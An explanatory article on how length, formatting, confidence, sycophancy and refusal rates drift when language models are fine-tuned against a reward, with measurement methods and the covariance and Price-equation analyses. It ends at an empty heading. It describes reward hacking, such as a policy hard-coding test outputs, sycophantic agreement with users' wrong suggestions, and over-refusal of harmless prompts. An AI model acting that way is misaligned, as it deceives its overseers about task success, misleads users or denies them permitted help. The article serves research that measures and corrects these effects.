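# Which Output Properties Drift When Language Models Are Fine-Tuned Against a Reward

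## How a reward trains a language model, and what it leaves open

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers first train it on a large body of text, much of it from the web. Then they fine-tune it, training it further toward a narrower goal, such as answering questions well. In one common kind of fine-tuning, each response to a prompt receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely.

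This kind of training also changes responses in unintended ways. They may become longer, more confident or more flattering to the user. An unrewarded property is a measurable feature of responses that the people who set the reward did not mean to reward or punish. Its drift is the change in its average level from before this training to after it, measured on the same prompts.

### From web text to a reward

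A model trained only on web text is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of other web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

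In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, and continue training another copy, called the policy. Given a prompt, each defines a probability distribution over responses.

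The next step is to collect preferences, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement from the start.

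From such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted about 72% of preferences from the contractors whose data they were trained on, and about 70% from other contractors.

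Some tasks need no reward model. In mathematics or programming, a check can provide a verifiable reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Current training recipes often combine verifiable rewards with reward models. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. In production, developers repeat the training steps and keep revising the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

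### How the policy learns from the reward

Two algorithms do much of this work. Both let the policy write responses, score them, and raise or lower the probability of what it wrote according to the advantage, meaning how much better a response scored than the average response to the same prompt. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates that average with a second network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the original run, and computes

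advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal on that prompt.

The most important detail for drift is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the reward arrives only at the end. The step that solved the problem is reinforced as much as the greeting, the headings and the "certainly" at the start. Over thousands of responses, much of this cancels out, because a greeting appears in good and bad answers alike. But a feature that appears more often in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones tends to become more common.

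### The objective and its optimum

Behind most of these methods lies one objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π writes. The second is the KL penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger coefficient β makes the penalty stronger. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from. Some recent training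 recipes with verifiable rewards, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the KL penalty.

If the policy could take any shape at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimum multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 80% probability and an effusive one 20%, and the effusive answer's reward is one point higher. Its probability rises to 40% with β = 1, to 65% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula helps explain how reward training reweights what the model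 could already write.

DPO (direct preference optimization) turns the formula around. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

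−log σ(β · log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β · log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The policy still contains a reward, expressed as the log-ratio, and any bias in the pairs can reach the policy through it.

Best-of-N uses a reward without training the model. It samples N responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, so increasing N shows, with little compute, how optimizing for that reward changes the outputs.

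### Why comparisons leave the reward open

A reward model is inferred from comparisons between responses, and many different rewards fit the same comparisons. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

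Suppose that in every pair the raters saw, the clearer answer was also the longer one. A reward for clarity, a reward for length, and any mixture of the two would then fit the data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same sort would not distinguish between them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the reward stays underdetermined whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one. This ambiguity matters little while responses resemble those the raters compared. It matters a great deal once the policy can write long answers that are not clear, because a reward model that learned to reward length will still score them highly.

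Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can still produce different policies, because the optimum depends on exp(reward/β) and therefore on the size of the gaps between rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the example above, if the reward model gave the effusive answer a lead of two points instead of one, that answer's probability would rise to 65% at β = 1, with the ranking unchanged.

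A rater's choice may reflect what the rater values, how closely the rater looked, or a default the rater fell back on. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these, because for any candidate reward, some set of defaults accounts for the same choices. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind therefore cannot, by themselves, recover what raters would prefer on reflection. That requires further assumptions or a different kind of data.

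*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration, and the behavior of the resulting policy. Its raw score does not measure absolute quality.

### Three meanings of "unrewarded"

Calling a property "unrewarded" means that people didn't intend to reward it. The reward may still favor the property or something that comes with it, or it may be unrelated to the property.

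A mis-scored property is one that the reward favors although nobody meant it to. For example, a teacher who means to grade only the argument may give neat handwriting better marks without noticing, and the pupils' handwriting improves. In the same way, raters who like to hear their own opinions confirmed make a reward model favor agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show formally how a bias in the comparisons produces a reward that favors agreement. (They write the objective with 1/β where most others write β, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker penalty.) Verifiable rewards can also mis-score. A checker that accepts an answer only in a certain layout rewards the layout, and Shapira and colleagues would count this as a fault in the specification.

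Mis-scoring makes reward hacking possible. In reward hacking, a policy earns reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. For example, a policy rewarded for passing tests may write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. A milder example is a policy that writes longer answers because the reward model overrates length.

Training can change a property that the reward does not score, even when the reward contains no error. If a teacher marks only the final answers in arithmetic, pupils who write out their working get more answers right, so the habit spreads although it earns no marks. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call such a property a hitchhiker. They compare it to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness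 alone. They also built a toy case with a known cause, using 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality set each response's chance of reward. A separate yes-or-no trait did not affect the reward but was either more common or less common among high-quality responses. Under GRPO, the trait spread when it was more common among those responses and declined when it was less common. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking because it does not exploit a flaw in the reward.

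The color of a pupil's ink is an unlinked property: it has nothing to do with the marks in either classroom, so the reward gives it no steady push. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. The five whose initial correlation with reward was near zero stayed close to their starting levels, apart from some temporary changes. A near-zero initial correlation doesn't guarantee stability, though, because correlations can shift during training. The same parameters also produce every response, so an update on one kind of prompt can disturb responses to others. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests unrelated to its reward. They greatly reduced the decline by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

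Mis-scored properties, hitchhikers and unlinked properties can look alike on a chart of drift, but they call for different remedies. A mis-scored property needs a better reward, or better comparisons to learn it from. A hitchhiker involves no mistake to repair, so developers have to decide whether they mind it and, if they do, act against it deliberately, for instance by subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. For an unlinked property, it makes sense to check first whether the change is more than sampling noise. To help tell a mis-scored property from a hitchhiker, developers can change only that property in a finished response and score it again. If the score moves, the reward is reacting to the property itself. A property may well be both mis-scored and a hitchhiker. For example, raters may favor long answers for their length, and long answers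 may also contain more of what the user needed.

### The properties to follow

Seven kinds of property recur in the research on drift:

- Length is the number of words or tokens in a response.
- Formatting covers headings, lists, bold type, emoji and other layout.
- Verbal habits are the words and turns of phrase to which a model returns again and again.
- Variety is the extent to which a model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another.
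- Expressed confidence is how sure a response says or sounds that it is, as distinct from calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, under which answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
- Agreement with the user, or praise, counts as sycophancy where accuracy or sound judgment speaks against it.
- Refusal means declining a request, and over-refusal means declining one that is harmless.

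## Measuring the properties before and during training

To measure drift, the developer first sets aside prompts that will not be used in training. Before training begins, the developer has the reference model answer these prompts and scores the answers for each property. During training, the developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts under the same settings, and the developer compares its average scores with the reference model's.

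The settings have to stay fixed because changing some of them can shift an average even when the model hasn't changed. These include the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), the limit on response length, and the version of any model that does the scoring. The training log is a poor substitute for these measurements because each training batch contains different prompts, and an unchanged model will give longer responses to a batch with more essay questions. Saving the responses is also useful, so that anyone who notices an odd pattern late in the run can check when it began.

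Scoring only the last checkpoint doesn't show how the properties changed during training. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking traits throughout a run, and they measured sycophancy every five updates in runs of 100. In their mathematics experiment, which ran for 20 updates, the internal features that moved had mostly leveled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising. The early checkpoints should therefore be close together.

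Published lists of properties to track differ. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy, but not refusal or variety. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, and sycophancy. They recommend measuring these on responses the reward has already shaped, through training or best-of-N, because they prove that benchmarks of fixed responses cannot establish that a bias is gone.

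### Properties that a script can count

| Property | Measure | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mean tokens per response, plus the median and the longest 5% | A limit on response length cuts off the longest answers and hides growth |
| Formatting | Share of responses with a list, bold type, a heading or an emoji; marks per 100 words | Total marks rise with length even when the style stays the same |
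| Hedging | Words such as "perhaps", "might" and "I'm not sure" per 100 words | A word list misses unusual hedges and counts "might" in the sense of strength |
| Variety | Distinct answers among, say, 10 responses to one prompt | The count depends on the number of responses, and two wordings of one answer can pass for two |

Token counts are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, as a policy and its own reference model do. For other comparisons, character counts are safer, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters. Averages can also hide changes, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. If half the responses grow longer and half grow shorter, the mean may not change.

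When measuring variety, it is useful to report the share of response pairs that match alongside the number of distinct answers. Suppose eight of ten responses recommend the same book and the other two each recommend a different one. There are three distinct answers, and 28 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 62%. Unlike the number of distinct answers, this share does not tend to rise or fall as more responses are drawn.

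### Stated confidence

The developer measures stated confidence by asking the model questions with known answers and having it give a probability that each of its answers is right. Lamparth and colleagues did this with 1,000 trivia questions and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether each answer matched the accepted one. The average stated probability shows whether confidence is rising, and two other statistics relate confidence to accuracy.

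Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, here ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are averages within that bin. If 600 of 1,000 answers state 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while 400 state 60% and are right 55% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The main flaw of ECE is that a model can score a perfect zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

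AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at separating them, and 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Its weakness is that it does not change if every stated confidence rises by the same ten points.

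Lamparth and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose stated confidence averaged 81% and whose accuracy was 56%. Its ECE was 0.26 and its AUROC was 0.71. The ECE nearly equals the 25-point gap between average confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. These figures don't measure tone. A response can sound certain without stating a number, so hedge words must be counted separately.

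### Changes of answer under pressure

In a common test of sycophancy, the model answers a question, the user objects ("Are you sure?"), and the evaluator records whether the answer changes. The regressive flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the objection, and the overall flip rate is the share of all answers that change. Before any further training, the same Llama model had rates of 65% and 72% respectively, which left little room for either to rise. Some answers would also change without an objection. Repeating the question neutrally measures how often this happens and gives a baseline to subtract.

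Soubki and colleagues used a test that includes its own baseline. They gave a small model 512 multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each in two versions in which the user suggested a different wrong option. They measured how often the model picked a given wrong option when the user suggested it, minus how often it picked that option when the user suggested the other one. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic scores near zero, because its errors do not follow the suggestion. The test is narrow, however, and cannot detect praise for a weak essay.

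### Refusals on harmful and on harmless prompts

Harmless and harmful prompts need separate refusal rates, because a single rate can stay flat while a model begins to refuse harmless requests and fulfill harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a small handwritten set of prompts for this purpose. Its safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a difficult subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

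*ORFuzz* (2025) reports that fixed prompt sets often fail to provoke over-refusal in newer models, so a refusal rate near zero may only mean that the prompts have become too easy. A developer can add harder prompts, but selecting those that the reference model refused once would bias the comparison. Some of those refusals happened by chance, so the trained policy would seem to refuse less even if nothing had changed. Selecting prompts that a different model refuses avoids this problem.

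Counting refusals also requires deciding how to treat partial ones, such as a response that answers half the question and declines the rest. A search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss many of these. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) classifies responses as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. It has 580 prompts for single exchanges and another set for longer conversations.

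### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the reference model refuses 2% of harmless prompts and the developer wants to notice a rise to 4%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). For two independent samples, the number of prompts needed per checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

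where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, this gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts. A rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800. The 250 safe prompts of XSTest can reliably detect only a jump from 2% to about 7%.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints helps if the analysis compares the results prompt by prompt. If the model newly refuses 3% of prompts and stops refusing 1%, the refusal rate rises by two points. A paired test (McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed) needs about 780 prompts to detect this rise. Sampling several responses per prompt helps less than adding prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

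Checking more often produces more false positives. Seven properties at 20 checkpoints make 140 comparisons, and at the 5% level about seven would look significant even if nothing had changed. It makes sense to name the important comparisons in advance and to retest any other significant result on new responses. Using more prompts does not reveal whether a second training run would drift the same way, so Lamparth and colleagues trained four runs per setting and computed their intervals from the variation between runs as well as between responses.

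### How one measure contaminates another

Many properties, including sycophancy and tone, require judgment, and developers usually use another language model as the judge. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that such judges favor longer responses, and that their preference differs from human raters'. If training lengthens responses, a judge's scores for other properties may change because of the added length.

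Suppose a judge flags 20% of short responses and 40% of long ones as too agreeable, whichever model wrote them. The reference model writes 80% short responses, and the trained policy writes 80% long ones. The flagged share then rises from 24% to 36%, although the two models have the same rate at each length. Computing the rate separately for short and long responses, then averaging the two with the same weights for both models, corrects for this and gives a difference of zero here.

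Comparing responses of matched length can also hide part of a real change. If the policy has become more flattering by adding a paragraph of praise, the extra length is part of the flattery. Both the matched and unmatched figures are therefore worth reporting. To test whether length alone affects the judge, a developer can pad some responses with neutral text and check whether their agreement scores change.

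*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made this kind of adjustment common. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge model compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. Models could raise their win rate by writing more. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length. It then computes the win rate the model would have if both responses were the same length. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, to 0.98. Lamparth and colleagues note that even the adjusted win rate changes with length.

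Style control applies the same idea to formatting. RM-Bench, a 2025 test of reward models, includes pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing length or layout. Lamparth and colleagues report that the top-ranked reward model on RM-Bench averaged 70% overall, but it picked the better response in 89% of the pairs where style favored that response and in 47% of those where style favored the worse one.

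Whether two properties seem related can depend on how they are measured. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that a judge model labeled as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict, verdicts siding with the person were not reliably linked to response length. The two labels agreed on 72% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). A developer could therefore reach different conclusions about how length and sycophancy drift together, depending on which label they used.

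### Finding drift that nobody listed

The search that needs the least compute compares word frequencies. For each word, a script counts how many responses contain it at the reference model and at a checkpoint, then ranks the words by the change. Counting responses instead of occurrences prevents one repetitive answer from dominating. Among thousands of words, some will move by chance, so the top of the list needs to be checked on new prompts. This method can expose habits that nobody would think to list, such as the spread of the word "goblin" in answers from OpenAI's models. However, counts of words and phrases miss layout and other structural features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of preference pairs for superficial features that predict the preferred response, and most of those it found were structural, such as length thresholds and numbers of list items.

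A language model can describe many more kinds of differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) collected paired responses from two models to 1,000 real user prompts. One language model listed the differences within each pair, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge sees the behavior more in one response than in the other. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the response showing more of the behavior comes from the model the hypothesis names. Measuring the two separately matters for rare behavior. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but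 had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 pairs in 500.

The method found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed them by counting. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The comparison does not show which part of training caused these changes. The method also failed an important test. It was applied to a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, and it reported shorter and less detailed answers but missed the assumption. The method can find only differences that the prompts bring out, and few of the prompts could reveal this one.

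Kempf and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero for any one input. Many of these numbers track a single recognizable concept, and researchers call them interpretable features. The sparse-autoencoder version was about as accurate as the language-model version, but it described details such as "pipe and hyphen characters" where the language-model version described tables. It also missed that the financial-advice model's responses had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of two different models, likewise treats its findings as leads that need further testing.

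Researchers can also search a reward model for biases before any training. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors redundant spaces and invented content. Lamparth and colleagues report that the test used rewritten responses of unchanged length, and that the reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong judge model disfavored. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy need not learn every such bias.

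Output properties can also be measured earlier, in the human choices from which a reward model learns. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues studied seven preference datasets. They turned each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. The researchers used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate its effect on the raters' choice, holding the difference in response length constant.

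In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with Markdown formatting were 19 percentage points more likely to win, and refusals were 31 points less likely. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, raters by contrast marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices, so a good deal of what raters reward remains undescribed. These effects are correlations, and raters may not care about the features themselves, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not raters care about it.

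## Predicting which way a property will move

The held-out responses used to measure a property's starting level can also help predict its drift, provided the developer has several responses to each prompt from the reference model and the reward of each response. Features of high-scoring responses tend to become more common. Shapira and colleagues expressed this tendency as an exact formula, which also shows when the tendency fails.

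### The covariance rule

Let g be any measure of a response, such as its length in words, or a label that is 1 if the response contains a list and 0 if it does not. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, a response's new probability is its old probability times a weight, w = exp(r/β), divided by Z, which is the average weight under the reference model. The new average of g is therefore E_ref[g · w] / Z. Subtracting the old average gives the drift:

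drift = (E_ref[g · w] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. So a property becomes more common on a prompt exactly when it has positive covariance with the weights among the reference model's responses. We can calculate the right-hand side without a training run.

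For a yes-or-no property with prevalence p, the formula becomes

drift = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of responses with the property and m₀ the average weight of those without it. An equivalent form is easier to use by hand: the optimum multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that every response with the property receives a reward of 1.0 and every other response receives 0.5. The weights are then e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and their ratio is 2.72. A property with a prevalence of 30% has odds of 0.43. These rise to 1.16, which is a prevalence of about 54%. With the same reward advantage, a property that starts at 2% rises only to about 5%, and one that starts at 98% rises to just above 99%.

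The factor p(1 − p) accounts for this difference. It is largest when half of the responses show the property and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. If a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, it will almost never endorse the user's mistake, so a reward that favors agreement has little to amplify.

The formula uses the property's prevalence p on each individual prompt. Suppose 30% of a model's responses contain lists because 30% of the prompts always produce a list and the rest never do. Then p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt, and the formula predicts no drift. For the same reason, the covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged. If responses to coding questions tend to have both code blocks and high rewards, the two will be correlated across the dataset, but the policy can't increase its reward by switching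 to coding questions because it doesn't choose its prompts. Predicting drift therefore requires more than one response per prompt.

When the KL penalty is strong, the weight exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the rule simplifies to

drift ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β

For a yes-or-no property, this is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by β. In the example, it predicts a rise from 30% to 51% instead of 54%, and from 2% to 4% instead of 5%, which would be good enough for most purposes. The simpler form needs only average rewards. Shapira and colleagues proved that a property becomes more common on a set of prompts if its covariance with the reward is positive on average over that set and the penalty is strong enough. They also found that, on a fair number of benchmark prompts, reward models gave a higher average reward to agreeing with a user's mistake than to correcting it. The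 required penalty strength matters, but the theorem does not specify it.

### When rare high scores reverse the direction

Because the weight is exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with ordinary ones. For example, a property might appear in 30% of responses. If nine in ten of those responses earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, their average reward is 0.3. If every response without the property earns 0.5, the simplified rule predicts that the property will become rarer. With β = 5 it does, but only slightly, to 29.6%. With β = 1 it rises to 43%, and with β = 0.5 to 87%, because at β = 0.5 a response that earns 3 has a weight of 403 and one that earns 0.5 has a weight of 2.7.

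The direction of drift can depend on the strength of the penalty, so a short or cautious training run can wrongly predict the direction in a longer or less cautious one. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and the reward scores they measured also have differently shaped tails for agreeing and correcting responses. A developer should therefore compare the highest rewards in the two groups as well as the averages.

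Best-of-N has its own version of the rule. Let U be a response's reward quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If no two responses tie, then

drift = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N selects a response only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). With N = 4, selection makes a response at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely as before and halves the probability of one at the median. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely, and one at the median is practically never selected. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the rule for the KL-regularized optimum describes an ideal that PPO only approaches.

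Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of responses, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. It can also be misleading in its own way. Applied to the gamble, it gives the last three rows of this table:

| Optimization | Prevalence of the property |
|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 30% |
| KL penalty with β = 5 | 29.6% |
| KL penalty with β = 1 | 43% |
| KL penalty with β = 0.5 | 87% |
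| Best of 4 | 12% |
| Best of 16 | 39% |
| Best of 64 | 86% |

Best-of-4 usually selects one of the safe responses that earn 0.5, but 64 samples are likely to include at least one jackpot. A developer who used best-of-4 as a quick preview of training would have expected this property to become much rarer. Checking several values of N for a change of direction takes little extra compute, because the developer can reuse the same 64 scored responses per prompt for every smaller N.

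The same tail makes the covariance hard to estimate. Jackpots are 3% of all responses here, so a sample of 16 contains at least one for only about 39% of prompts. An estimate from few responses per prompt will usually understate the size of the covariance, and using the formula more carefully can't make up for responses that were never sampled.

### Following a property from one update to the next

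The covariance rule compares the start of training with an ideal end. Soubki and colleagues describe what happens in between, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track traits in evolving populations. Let s be a response's score for some property, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then the property's average changes by

change = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

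where both terms are averages over the old policy's responses. The first term, called selection, is the part of the change that comes from making some responses more likely and others less so. The second, called transmission, covers changes in the scores themselves, with Δs the change in a given response's score.

The second term, transmission, is zero for any property of the text, such as how flattering an answer is, because the property doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote the text. Transmission matters for properties inside the model, because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update. If a single update took the policy from the reference model to the KL-regularized optimum, ω would equal exp(r/β)/Z, and the selection term would again be the covariance rule.

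Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a remark such as "Another person suggested D" and rewarded it only for correct answers. In five training conditions, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth condition had no suggestions. They ran each condition with three random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

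Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the 10%, 25% and no-suggestion conditions, wrong suggestions had a measured influence near zero at the end. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, while one that is right 50% of the time doubles the score of a model that cannot do the arithmetic. The reward was free of error in every condition. Following the suggestion spread because it helped models answer the training questions correctly, which makes it closer to a learned strategy than to a side effect of selecting for something else. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would have had less to gain from it.

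The covariance rule applies to the prompts on which the policy trains, and what the policy learns there carries over to other prompts. In the experiment's test questions, every suggestion was wrong, so following one could never have earned a reward. A developer who had estimated the covariance between sycophancy and reward on those questions would have predicted less sycophancy and been badly wrong. Before training, the developer therefore needs to measure how the property relates to reward on a sample of the training prompts, and the property's starting level on the held-out prompts.

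The Price equation avoided this problem because it uses the actual change in each response's probability on the test questions. To estimate the selection term, Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from one checkpoint and computed how likely the next checkpoint was to write the same responses. They added up these estimates over the run and compared the total with the change measured on separate samples. On a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion, the average estimate for each condition ended within 0.033 of the measured change.

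Their second test of the equation was the experiment with GSM8K school mathematics problems and the internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They tracked the five features with the most positive initial correlation with reward, the five with the most negative, and the five controls with a near-zero correlation, chosen from the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder at the model's 12th layer. They trained only the layers above the 12th so that a given text would always produce the same feature values and the transmission term would be zero.

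Features with a positive initial correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative one less active. The estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a regression slope of 1.02. The initial correlation predicted direction well but did not determine how far a feature would move or by what path. Freezing the lower layers kept the features' meanings fixed in this experiment, but those meanings may shift when developers train a whole model.

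The Price equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, so the estimate and the measurement can differ only through sampling error. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore expected here, although it would be astonishing for a forecast. The equation also needs ω, which nobody knows until the update has been made. Soubki and colleagues accordingly call it an accounting mechanism. It can show, after the fact, that a property spread because responses with that property gained probability, but it cannot by itself predict later changes. Forecasting requires a further assumption about how ω will evolve. Physicists who study turbulence face the same difficulty and call such an assumption a closure.

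### Properties to which the reward is indifferent

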